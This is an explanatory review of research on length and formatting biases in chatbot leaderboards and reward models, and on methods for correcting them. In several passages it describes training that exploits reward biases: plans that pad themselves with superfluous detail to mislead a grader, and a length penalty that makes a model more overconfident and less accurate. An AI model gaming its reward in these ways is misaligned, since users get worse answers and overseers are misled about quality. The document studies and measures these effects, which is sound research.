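Arena has used the same technique for other biases. In May 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats with a single model. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

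Arena has a newer ranking option that tries to measure part of an answer's substance directly. Arena has checked more than two million factual claims from real conversations, and this ranking combines the results with the votes, with a default weight of 25% for accuracy. Readers have to turn it on under "Corrections", according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*.

Arena also trains a reward model on millions of these votes and uses it to estimate a new model's score before enough people have voted. For models released after April 2026, its rankings correlated at more than 0.98 with those from live votes. A reward model that predicts votes this accurately may well have learned voters' preference for length too. Style control corrects only the published ranking, so it would not remove that preference from the reward model.

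### A second leaderboard: SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) gathers votes in a different setting. People chat with a model of their choice and occasionally see its next answer beside one from another model. They can skip the comparison before seeing the answers, and the models' names stay hidden until they vote. Most prompts are conversational, and only 12.4% involve coding. The users' median age is 31, and almost nine in ten have a college degree.

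The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures don't add up to 100% because users can also call both answers good or both bad. They also aren't corrected for model quality, so part of the gap could exist because the models that write more are better.

Scale AI then controlled for style by adding the differences in tokens, Markdown elements and loading time between the two answers to its Bradley–Terry regression. Unlike Arena, it uses plain differences, so 20 extra tokens count the same in a short answer as in a long one. The table shows how some rankings changed under each control.

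| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markup | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and dropped the most in rank under length control. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Small changes in rank mean less, because a model's rank is one more than the number of models that clearly beat it, and models with overlapping margins of error can share a rank.

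OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for markup. Through the interface Scale AI used, o3 often returned plain text where other models returned Markdown, and Scale AI showed users the raw output. Its low rank therefore came partly from missing formatting, which a developer could fix with one line of instructions. With all three controls, o3 ranked ninth again, so the other two controls cancelled out its gain from markup control.

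Users seemed to prefer slower answers even after the regression accounted for length and markup. Scale AI suggests that people may read a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that the regression may omit another feature that explains the pattern. A slow answer may come from a model that reasons longer before replying, and that reasoning may improve the content.

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, uses Arena's votes and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Among models with similar benchmark scores, voters liked reasoning models less on average, which Caoui attributes to their slower replies. The two studies use different sites and adjust for different things, so either could be right about its own users. But few people would choose to wait longer for the same text. If the loading-time weight reflects better content, the length weight could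 too.

### Can style control remove real merit?

LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational. Nobody assigned styles to answers at random, so an unmeasured factor could make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS gives the example of a model writing out its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer but may also help the model get it right and let the reader check it.

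An invented example shows how the correction can go wrong. Suppose beginners judge a running plan only by whether it includes a week-by-week schedule. Model A includes one in 80% of its answers and model B in 40%. A schedule adds one unit of length, and nothing else affects length. An answer with a schedule beats one without it 65% of the time. If both answers or neither have one, each is equally likely to win.

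A has a schedule and B doesn't in 48% of comparisons, and the reverse is true in 8%. A's overall win rate is therefore 0.48 × 65% + 0.08 × 35% + 0.44 × 50% = 56%. A deserves its lead because it gives people what they want more often. But in every comparison, the length gap is enough to predict the vote without assuming any difference between the models. Style control therefore attributes A's whole lead to length and rates the two models equal, at 50%.

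Suppose instead that voters don't care about schedules and just like long answers. This time the correction would be right, because A's lead came only from its length. But the votes and the corrected scores would be the same as before, so collecting more votes wouldn't help tell the two cases apart.

Dubois and colleagues call the difference in length a mediator, a step on the path from the model to the vote. Controlling for a mediator removes every effect that passes through it, whether the extra length is padding or a useful schedule. The corrected score therefore doesn't show which model gives better answers when each writes at its usual length.

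The value of a format also depends on the request. Caoui contrasts a prompt for a "concise Python script" with one for a detailed, structured plan for a trip to Paris, where the user probably wants lists or headings. In estimates from Arena's votes, bold text, tables and structured lists added the most value when people wanted information or practical guidance, such as how to start running. Arena's overall ranking uses the same weight for lists across all kinds of prompt, so it could deduct too much for the lists in a well-organised plan and too little for the bullets in a chatty reply.

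Caoui also estimates how much users gained from better models between July 2024 and July 2025. For practical guidance, improvements in features such as tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44% to 47% of the gain. For coding, greater intelligence accounted for 71%. These estimates treat a vote as a measure of what the user values, so they can't show that voters are right to like formatting. If voters are right, style control removes from the scores a large part of what makes an assistant useful for practical guidance.

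The correction can also remove too little, because Arena's four original features don't include tables, line breaks or the number of topics in an answer. As with AlpacaEval's correction, any credit a short plan gets for the topics it covers stays in the score. The controlled ranking therefore doesn't measure content alone, and it isn't a reliable lower limit on content either.

Arena's length weight may partly reflect better content. In an experiment with edited answers, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that most readers chose the shorter versions over the longer rewrites, which makes it less likely that people simply prefer long text. The experiment was too small to show how much of Arena's 56% comes from better content.

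### What a randomised trial would add

Arena already chooses at random which models answer a prompt, but the style of each answer depends on the model. A trial would randomise the style as well. This would be easy for markup, because the site could toss a coin to decide whether to display each answer with its formatting or as plain text. The words would be identical, and the coin toss would not depend on the prompt, the model or the quality of the answer, so any difference in win rates would come from the formatting.

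Length is harder to isolate, because cutting an answer usually removes content. A better design would start with a short answer and make two longer versions of equal length, one padded with encouragement and the other with useful detail added. Each voter would compare a randomly chosen version with the same rival answer. The difference in win rate between the short and padded versions would measure the effect of padding, and the difference between the two long versions would measure the value of the useful detail. With enough votes, Arena could also check whether the results differ between a request for a twelve-week schedule and a simple question about how to start.

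LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned to run randomised trials on length and markup. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues still described their analysis as observational, and Arena's changelog up to October 2026 records no such trial. Smaller experiments have compared edited answers, but none used Arena's voters.

Even a large trial would measure only which answer people choose when they see two side by side. Someone who asks how to start running, for example, votes before going on a first run and may not find out for weeks whether the plan was any good.

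## Do people and reward models prefer plans with more steps?

In the most direct experiment on this question so far, people preferred plans with fewer steps. On trivia questions, the AI raters favoured plans with more steps, but they had no clear preference in maths. Neither people nor AI raters were very good at picking the plan that worked better. The tasks were short, though, and people seem to accept or even want more elaborate plans for research, travel and programming.

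### Choosing a plan and then following it

Balepur and colleagues ran the experiment on Planorama, a website they built where people could both vote on plans and use them. Half of its 300 questions were maths word problems, and half were trivia questions that need several facts, such as how many stars are on the flag of the country where a singer's spouse is a citizen. Each question came with two plans by the same language model, so a gap in votes can't be due to a better model writing one of them. The plans gave guidance without revealing the answer and averaged about three steps.

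About two-thirds of the 126 participants first saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called a tie. The site then gave them one of the two plans at random. It showed the plan one step at a time, and they had three minutes to find the answer with a calculator or a web search. The other participants went straight to following a plan. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

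A plan counted as helpful if people answered correctly on their first try and did so quickly. Simple averages could mislead, because a skilled person may succeed with a poor plan. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing. For accuracy, it gives the chance that person j succeeds with question and plan i as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \text{logistic}\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

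Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. The curve is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, but it compares a person with a question instead of one answer with another. A similar equation models how long correct answers took. Since both plans are for the same question, the plan that gives it the lower difficulty is more helpful.

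Six reward models from 2024 also scored every plan. GPT-4o judged each pair twice, once in each order, and its choice counted only if it picked the same plan both times. Separately, GPT-4o followed the plans itself as an agent with similar tools.

### Fewer steps for people, more for models

To find out what drove the choices, Balepur and colleagues measured how the two plans in each pair differed in five features, including the number of steps and the average number of words per step. They used a linear regression to predict the votes and the helpfulness from these differences. An asterisk marks weights that could easily be due to chance.

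| | People's choice | Models' choice | Helpfulness to people | Helpfulness to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: one more step | −0.08 | +0.17 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Maths: one more step | −0.12 | +0.01* | −0.01* | +0.01* |
| Trivia: one more word per step | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.03* |
| Maths: one more word per step | −0.02 | −0.01* | 0.00* | 0.00* |

The weights in the first column predict the gap between the two plans' shares of the vote. A weight of −0.08 means one extra step would turn an even split into about 46 to 54 against the longer plan. In maths, the split would be about 44 to 56. The models' column pools GPT-4o and the six reward models, so it doesn't show whether all of them favoured extra steps in trivia. The helpfulness columns use the difficulty scale from the formula above, so their −0.20 can't be compared directly with −0.08.

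In trivia, the reward models favoured plans with more steps, even though the extra steps made plans less helpful to people and to the GPT-4o agent. Each extra step in a trivia plan probably meant another web search. In maths, the number of steps made no measurable difference to helpfulness, but people still voted for shorter plans.

The weights also suggest that people and models respond to different features of a plan. Suppose a trivia plan has three steps of 12 words. Adding a fourth 12-word step lowers its appeal to people by 0.08 and raises its appeal to models by 0.17. Splitting the original 36 words into four steps of nine words instead changes its appeal to people by −0.08 + 3 × 0.04, or +0.04, and its appeal to models by 0.17 + 3 × 0.03, or +0.26. People barely mind the split, so in trivia they seem to object mainly to extra words, whereas the models favour the division into steps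 itself. This is rough arithmetic on rounded weights, and in maths people would still slightly prefer three steps. But the result fits the experiments on edited answers, in which most people liked lists and disliked padding.

The models' choices were also easier to predict from a plan's surface features than people's choices were. The five features accounted for 58% of the variation in the models' choices for trivia and 37% for maths, compared with 14% and 12% for people. They accounted for 5% or less of the variation in how much the plans helped people.

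### Picking the plan that works

The table shows how often each rater's choice matched the plan that was more helpful to people. Guessing would give 50%.

| Rater | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of people | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
| GPT-4o agent, after trying both plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

The highest score was 63%, from the agent, which had used the plans. With 150 questions of each kind, guessing would usually score between 42% and 58%, so most of these results are hard to distinguish from chance. The reward models did even worse at predicting which plan would help the agent, scoring 35% to 43%, so they tended to pick the wrong one.

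Part of the problem is that the measure of helpfulness is noisy, because only eight or nine people tried each plan on average. Suppose one plan really leads 80% of people to the right answer and the other 65%. If nine people try each, the worse plan will do at least as well about a third of the time, so even a rater who always picked the better plan would score well below 100%.

A second result avoids this problem. Because the site assigned plans at random, Balepur and colleagues could compare how people did with the plan they had chosen and with the one they had rejected. People were about as accurate and as fast with either. So the poor match between votes and results isn't just due to different plans suiting different people.

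Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 cases in which most people had chosen the less helpful plan. In one, people had to find out which country invented the sport that the Auckland Aces play. The more popular plan was to look this up in a single search, but the search tool sent one person who tried it to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the right answer. In a maths question, every voter chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. In both cases, an extra step may have put people off the plan that worked, so a preference for short plans can mislead too.

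### Does human taste explain the extra steps?

Human taste alone may not explain sprawling plans. Reward models could learn a preference for long plans from raters, and training could exaggerate it. But in Planorama, people voted against extra steps, and the models favoured them anyway in trivia. If the same thing happens in ordinary training, a policy could learn to write more steps than people want, especially if LLM judges supply the preference data.

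But the Planorama participants, unlike typical raters, had good reason to dislike extra steps. They knew they would have to follow a plan against the clock, and the twelve with the best accuracy and speed each won an extra $50. Most preference data comes from people or models that only read the answers, so the reward models could still have learned their preference for steps from human raters. Researchers could test this by asking a second group to vote on the same plans without having to follow them.

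The plans were also very different from a twelve-week programme. The language models were prompted to keep the number of steps low, and extra steps mostly divided up a fixed task or added a check. For example, two plans for a question about packs of beads had five and three steps but led to the same calculation. The equivalent in the twelve-week programme would be listing jogging and walking as separate steps, whereas a sprawling plan adds new subgoals such as diet and a race. Planorama is therefore better evidence of how finely people like a task divided than of how much they want a plan to cover.

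Showing one step at a time may have made long plans less helpful than they would be on an ordinary page, where readers can skip ahead. The six reward models often agreed with one another on more than 80% of pairs, so their results are not six independent pieces of evidence.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the step-count test with reward models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models might behave differently, since some recent reward models penalise long maths solutions and at least one recent LLM judge prefers concise answers.

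### Research plans

Open-ended plans are a better test of scope because no single correct answer determines what they have to cover. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to plan research projects. They took research goals from published papers and gave each a checklist of ten requirements. A frozen copy of the starting model graded the plans. For each requirement, it also checked seven general guidelines, including one on efficient use of money and effort. Plans grew much longer in early runs, as often happens when training rewards coverage, so the team penalised any plan over 750 words.

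Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans written before and after training, covering 100 research goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Question | Experts who chose the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which meets the requirements better? | 77.1% |
| Which investigation is more thorough? | 72.5% |
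| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which has fewer unnecessary steps and less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The experts usually preferred the trained model's plans even though they found them more bloated. If ties were rare, at least a third of the judgements must have favoured the trained model's plan overall but rated the other plan better on unnecessary steps. Unlike the Planorama participants, these experts apparently thought a more thorough plan was worth some extra complexity. However, they were rating plans for a graduate student to carry out, and nobody did the research to see which plan worked better.

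The model that graded the plans seems not to have detected the added complexity. Its efficiency scores for the plans rose during training, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, which the team used as a stronger check, fell. Plans from late in training also contained more superfluous details, which Goel and colleagues suspect misled the grader. They used an earlier version of the trained model for the expert comparison, so the experts probably saw a milder form of the problem.

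This happened despite the word limit, so a cap on length does not prevent a plan from becoming too complicated. The study doesn't show that the grader favoured extra steps for their own sake. The model may have added them to meet more of the checklist items, and some may have made the plans more thorough.

Graders can also give credit too easily. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) compared five OpenAI models with human experts at grading 30 research plans against yes-or-no checklists. Every model was more likely to accept an item that the experts had rejected than to reject one they had accepted. This error could favour plans that touch on many topics, because each brief mention gives the grader another chance to wrongly accept an item.

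### When people want an elaborate plan

How much detail people want seems to depend on what they are planning. In the interviews for *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, 14 people used ChatGPT to plan something in their own lives. Those organising trips and events wanted specific plans they could carry out. One person planning two weeks in Japan complained that the first plan was "very general" and told ChatGPT to ask more questions. People with goals such as better health or less stress often resisted detailed plans and treated them as outlines to adapt.

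The researchers think this is because a trip has fixed dates and parts that depend on one another, while a health goal has to fit into a routine that keeps changing. If so, someone taking up running may have little use for a twelve-week table. But people can want both structure and freedom. One participant, planning how to manage anxiety, said that "too detailed plans make me anxious" but also that dividing big goals into small tasks gave a sense of control. The sample was small, and the researchers did not check whether people carried out their plans.

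People may also choose a demanding plan if they believe it works better. In *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two training plans an app should show a first-time runner who wanted to finish a five-kilometre race in under 26 minutes. The demanding plan gave anyone who followed it a better chance of success, but fewer people would follow it. About 74% of participants chose the demanding plan.

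In one version of the question, only 15% of users would follow the demanding plan, but 90% of those who did would reach their goal. For the easier plan, 90% of users would follow it, but only 15% of those would reach their goal. Either plan would therefore get about 13.5% of all users to their goal, so the more popular one would help hardly any more people. Across the study's scenarios, some participants thought a detailed plan would give people discipline, and others thought it would scare them away. The beginner in the running example has not set a target time, and nobody has told them which plan is more likely to work, so they might assume that the longer one is.

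More variety doesn't necessarily stop people from following an exercise plan. In *Bloom* (2025), people who planned their exercise with an AI coach included an average of 3.8 types of activity a week and completed 87% of their planned exercise time. A control group averaged 2.5 types and completed 83%. The difference in completion is small relative to the variation between participants, and participants could edit their plans during the study. The coach also did more than add variety, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

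Detailed plans are more attractive when an AI agent will do the work than when the reader has to do every step, as with a training plan for running. A programmer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) recommends writing a comprehensive plan with the agent before any nontrivial task. Another, in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), says it is better to settle the design first than to change the code later. These programmers spend some time reading a long plan, but it can save them hours of repairs.

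Even when an agent does the work, people can find a plan too detailed. One participant in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of an AI assistant for everyday tasks, called the assistant's plans "far, far too detailed in an unnecessary way". The researchers note that detail makes a plan harder to take in but can also help people spot its flaws.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested whether people like having a plan at all. They built a Plan Mode for Microsoft Excel, in which an AI agent asks questions and proposes a plan before it changes the spreadsheet. Each of the 24 participants did one task with Plan Mode and a similar one without it. They generally preferred Plan Mode, especially for creating a budget or schedule from scratch. Yet the finished spreadsheets had similar features, and almost everyone was very satisfied with both. Fourteen participants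 praised being able to edit the plan, but only two edited it directly.

As in Planorama, a preference for one kind of plan did not mean better results. The study doesn't show that people want long plans, because Kumar and colleagues limited each plan to seven one-sentence steps. The nine participants who stated the most requirements at the start enjoyed the version without a plan more than the version with one.

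Planning first may even have kept the agent's work smaller. Budgets had a median of 4.5 tables with Plan Mode and 10.5 without it. Each median comes from only about six spreadsheets, though, and the number of distinct features differed much less, at 9 and 10.5. Asking people what they wanted may have helped keep the budgets smaller, since they answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. An assistant could likewise ask the beginner, "Do you want to train for a race?" If not, most of the twelve-week programme is unnecessary.

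## What happens when the bias is taken out of the reward?

If a biased reward makes plans sprawl, training the same model on a corrected reward should make them shrink. Researchers have tried this with general questions. Several corrections removed between a third and all of the length that training would otherwise have added, but one barely changed the length. None of these studies counted the steps or subgoals in a plan, so they are better evidence that biased rewards cause long answers than that they cause plans to cover too much. Penalising length can make a model more overconfident and less accurate.

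### Training one model on two rewards

The cleanest comparison comes from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of internal numbers, then multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. Liu and colleagues found patterns in those numbers that track seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. They then changed only these weights, so that the score depended less on the features that influenced it most.

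The researchers trained two small language models with the original reward and again with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the models' answers for unnecessary verbosity, where a lower score is better.

| | Before training | Original reward | Edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: average words | 274 | 331 | 285 |
| Qwen3-4B: verbosity | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: average words | 301 | 318 | 291 |
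| Llama-3.2-3B: verbosity | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Qwen's answers grew by 57 words with the original reward but only 11 with the edited one. The two rewards differed only in the edit, so the features it targeted probably caused about four-fifths of the growth. Claude rated the quality of Qwen's answers slightly higher with the edited reward and Llama's about the same. But the edit can correct for several features at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

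Qwen's responses were already 274 words long before this training began. The biased reward explains most of the 57 words that the training added, but this experiment can't explain the original length. That may come from biased rewards in the developer's earlier training, or from something else.

### Subtracting the effect of length

A simpler correction leaves the reward model untouched and adjusts its scores afterwards. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of a part that reflects quality and a part that depends only on length:

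$$r(\text{answer}) = r^*(\text{answer}) + b(\text{length})$$

They estimate b for each answer from the scores of many answers of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight, and subtract it from the answer's score. Suppose the twelve-week running programme scores 1.3 and the three-sentence answer scores 1.0. If answers as long as the programme average 0.9 and answers as short as the three sentences average 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.4 and 0.5, so the short answer now scores higher.

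The correction needs no new training data, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. It raised the accuracy of 33 reward models on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points. Huang and colleagues then used the corrected scores to train two language models. Each reward model picked the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the team used DPO to train the language model on those pairs. The table shows the average length, in characters, of the resulting answers on AlpacaEval.

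| Language model and reward model | Before training | Original reward | Length penalty | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 1,967 | 2,438 | 1,996 | 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 | 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 1,521 | 2,106 | 1,426 | 1,780 |

Calibration removed all of the growth in Llama's answers and between 56% and 67% of the growth in Gemma's. It also raised the length-controlled win rate by about 7 to 10 points compared with the original reward.

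The length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 points per character, also stopped the growth. But a penalty would shorten answers even if the original reward had no preference for length, so this result is weak evidence about the cause. Calibration provides better evidence because it subtracts only the relationship between length and score found in the data. But if longer answers are better on average, calibration also removes some of the reward for that quality.

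### An edit that left answers just as long

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, adjust a reward model while it scores an answer. They looked for neurons (individual units in the network) whose activity rises or falls with the answer's length, bold text, exclamation marks, number of paragraphs or overlap with the user's wording. During scoring, they fix those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their typical values.

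With one small reward model, the edit raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9% but barely changed the length of its answers. They averaged 1,968 characters before training, 2,193 after training without the edit, and 2,201 after training with it. In all four combinations of language model and reward model, the edit changed the average length by no more than 40 characters.

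This could mean that the extra length doesn't come from a bias in the reward. But the edit also seems to have left most of the length preference in place, in which case the result can't show what would happen without the bias. On RewardBench pairs where the better answer is the shorter one, the edit raised the two reward models' accuracy by only about 0.1 points, while calibration raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 86.0%.

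Shinoda and colleagues also trained language models with Huang and colleagues' calibration. When the reward model was FsfairX, the calibration removed nearly all of the growth in length. When it was a small version of GRM, the calibration removed only about a third of the growth for Llama and 44% for Gemma. How much growth a correction removes therefore depends a lot on the reward model.

### Training a reward model to ignore style

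Developers can instead change what a reward model learns. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add a small classifier during training. The classifier uses the reward model's internal numbers for a pair of answers to predict which one has the unwanted feature, such as greater length. The reward model is trained to rank the answers correctly while making that prediction as hard as possible.

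The method reduces an estimate of the mutual information between the feature and the reward model's internal numbers. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when they are unrelated. It can detect patterns that a correlation misses, such as a preference for medium-length answers over both short and long ones.

To test the method on formatting, Li and colleagues planted the bias that Zhang and colleagues had used, with 0.7% of the training pairs favouring bold text and 1.4% favouring lists.

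| Training method | Chooses bold | Chooses list |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| Biased pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% |
| Separate scores for quality and format (Zhang and colleagues) | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 51.2% | 52.0% |

All three corrections brought the reward model's choices close to 50%. Deleting pairs made the model less accurate on RewardBench, as Zhang and colleagues had found. Li and colleagues' method raised accuracy on three of the benchmark's four parts and lowered it on the other. The test measured only a reward model's choices, not how much bold text an assistant writes.

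The effect on length was smaller. An ordinary reward model trained on the Skywork preference data gave higher scores to longer answers, with a correlation of 0.53 between length and score, and the new method reduced this only to 0.47. The preferred answers in that data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so a difference in average length can't explain the model's preference for longer answers. Llama 3.1 8B trained with the corrected reward averaged 679 tokens on a set of difficult prompts, compared with 754 for the original baseline.

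### Changing how much each example counts

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, keep the preference data but change the weight of each pair. They evaluate the resulting reward model on RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons and the less elaborate style in Hard ones, so a reward model that favours elaborate answers will do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

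Wang and colleagues first train a reward model normally and sample many slight variations of it. For each of about 74,500 training pairs, they check whether the variations that fit that pair better also do better or worse on Easy and Hard. They use the results to calculate a weight for each pair that should raise accuracy on Hard while lowering it on Easy, then train a new reward model on the reweighted data. About 5% of pairs get a negative weight, and for these the researchers swap the preferred and rejected answers.

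| Accuracy | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics, before | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| All topics, after | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Chat, before | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Chat, after | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.9% |

On chat questions, the new reward model did about equally well on Easy and Hard, so it no longer favoured elaborate answers overall. But its accuracy was about 9 points lower when the answers' styles differed than when they matched, so style still affected its choices. On code, Hard accuracy rose only from 29.1% to 29.4%. Because the researchers chose the weights using RM-Bench, the gains there may overstate the general improvement. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

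The new weights mostly reduced the influence of pairs where the preferred answer was longer. They also seemed to work against bullets and headings, but this pattern almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues looked only at pairs of similar length. As in the regressions on Arena's votes, part of the apparent formatting effect comes from length.

The correction had one serious side effect, on RM-Bench questions that sound risky but deserve a full answer. The correct choice there is often a long reply rather than a short refusal. On the Easy version of these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to training pairs in which raters had rejected a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment. A general push against length can do harm when the right answer is long, as it is when someone asks for a twelve-week schedule.

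### Testing against real votes

Most of these tests use answers that researchers have written or edited, but Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 real comparisons on Arena. In each pair, the voter chose the shorter answer, and the rejected one is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much Markdown. The pairs are all in English, involve a single question and exclude code.

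Five reward models agreed with the voter only 33% of the time on average, and the worst agreed only 20% of the time. After the edit described above, the average rose to 51%. Two ways of retraining the same reward models raised it only to 37% or 38%.

A reward model that picked at random would score about 50%, so the edit seems to have removed much of the preference for longer answers without making the reward models good at predicting these votes. A reward model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%, so a high score could mean that a correction has gone too far.

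### When a length penalty creates a new problem

Lamparth and colleagues examined what else changes when developers penalise length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with a modern reward model and subtracted a charge for every token:

$$\text{new reward} = \text{original reward} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

The model was trained four times at each of three penalty settings, with λ at 0, 4 and 8. Setting λ to 8 deducts 8 points for every extra 100 tokens. The table compares the runs without a penalty (λ = 0) with those at λ = 8.

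| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the chance that the model's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that its confidence did not help distinguish the two. The penalty shortened answers by about a sixth, but the model got more questions wrong and became more confident. TriviaQA asks for free-form answers to factual questions. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

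Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which suppressing one feature that the reward favours makes training push harder on another. They suggest that the model shortened its answers by cutting expressions of doubt, and that the reward model scored the result as confident. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

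Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty could therefore encourage a model to agree with users, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

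### Why fixed pairs can't show that a correction worked

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answer pairs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers quality, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses a simplified reward that adds up length, confidence and quality, where only quality really matters. The correction removes length from the sum. In the fixed test pairs, the three features are unrelated, so the corrected reward looks equally good whichever model developers go on to train. But when the features follow a normal distribution in the starting model's answers, the formula for the best policy gives

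$$\text{change in confidence} = -\frac{\text{cov}(\text{length, confidence})}{\beta}$$

$$\text{change in quality} = -\frac{\text{cov}(\text{length, quality})}{\beta}$$

Here, cov is the covariance, which is positive when two features tend to rise together, and β is the drift penalty. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be more hesitant, the covariance between length and confidence is negative, so the correction raises confidence. If its longer answers tend to be better, the correction lowers quality. These covariances depend on the model that developers train, so developers can't measure them from a fixed set of other models' answers.

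The same problem appeared when Lamparth and colleagues retested Huang and colleagues' calibration on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models now gave longer answers lower scores, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. When the researchers used the corrected scores to choose among a model's answers, the length-controlled win rate rose in two cases and fell in two others.

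Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another, though some may have done so. For five, true quality fell in at least one setting, but for two of them the fall appeared only in the retests. Studies of another 12 reported better results after training but didn't track enough other features to rule out a new bias. Studies of the remaining 13 didn't measure the trained model's true quality.

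They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or choose among its answers, and then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the results. Developers should repeat this with at least two different starting models. Even this can only rule out changes in the features measured, which do not include scope.

### A shorter plan can cover just as much

Suppose the twelve-week running programme has 600 tokens and the three-sentence answer has 60. With λ at 8, the penalty takes 48 points from the programme and 4.8 from the short answer. The programme would almost certainly lose, because to win it would need an original score more than 43.2 points higher.

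The penalty, though, like a sixty-word cap, would do little to limit scope. Any two 60-token answers lose the same 4.8 points however much they cover, so if the original reward rises with coverage, training could produce a terse plan with the same scope as the programme. Training might also remove a phrase such as "if you feel up to it", which uses tokens but could matter to a beginner.

The medical checklist experiments support this concern, because halving the length limit did little to make the answers more appropriate. Calibration has the same weakness as a penalty, since it subtracts the same amount from every answer of a given length. Correcting for bold text and lists would not remove the extra subgoals either.

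Claude's verbosity ratings in the experiment by Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring scope, but a plan can be concise and still include a race nobody asked for. Researchers could fill this gap fairly easily by giving everyday requests to the two versions of Qwen, one trained with the original reward and one with the edited reward, and counting how many subgoals in each plan the user never raised. If the counts were the same, the features the edit removed would explain the length of sprawling plans but not their scope.

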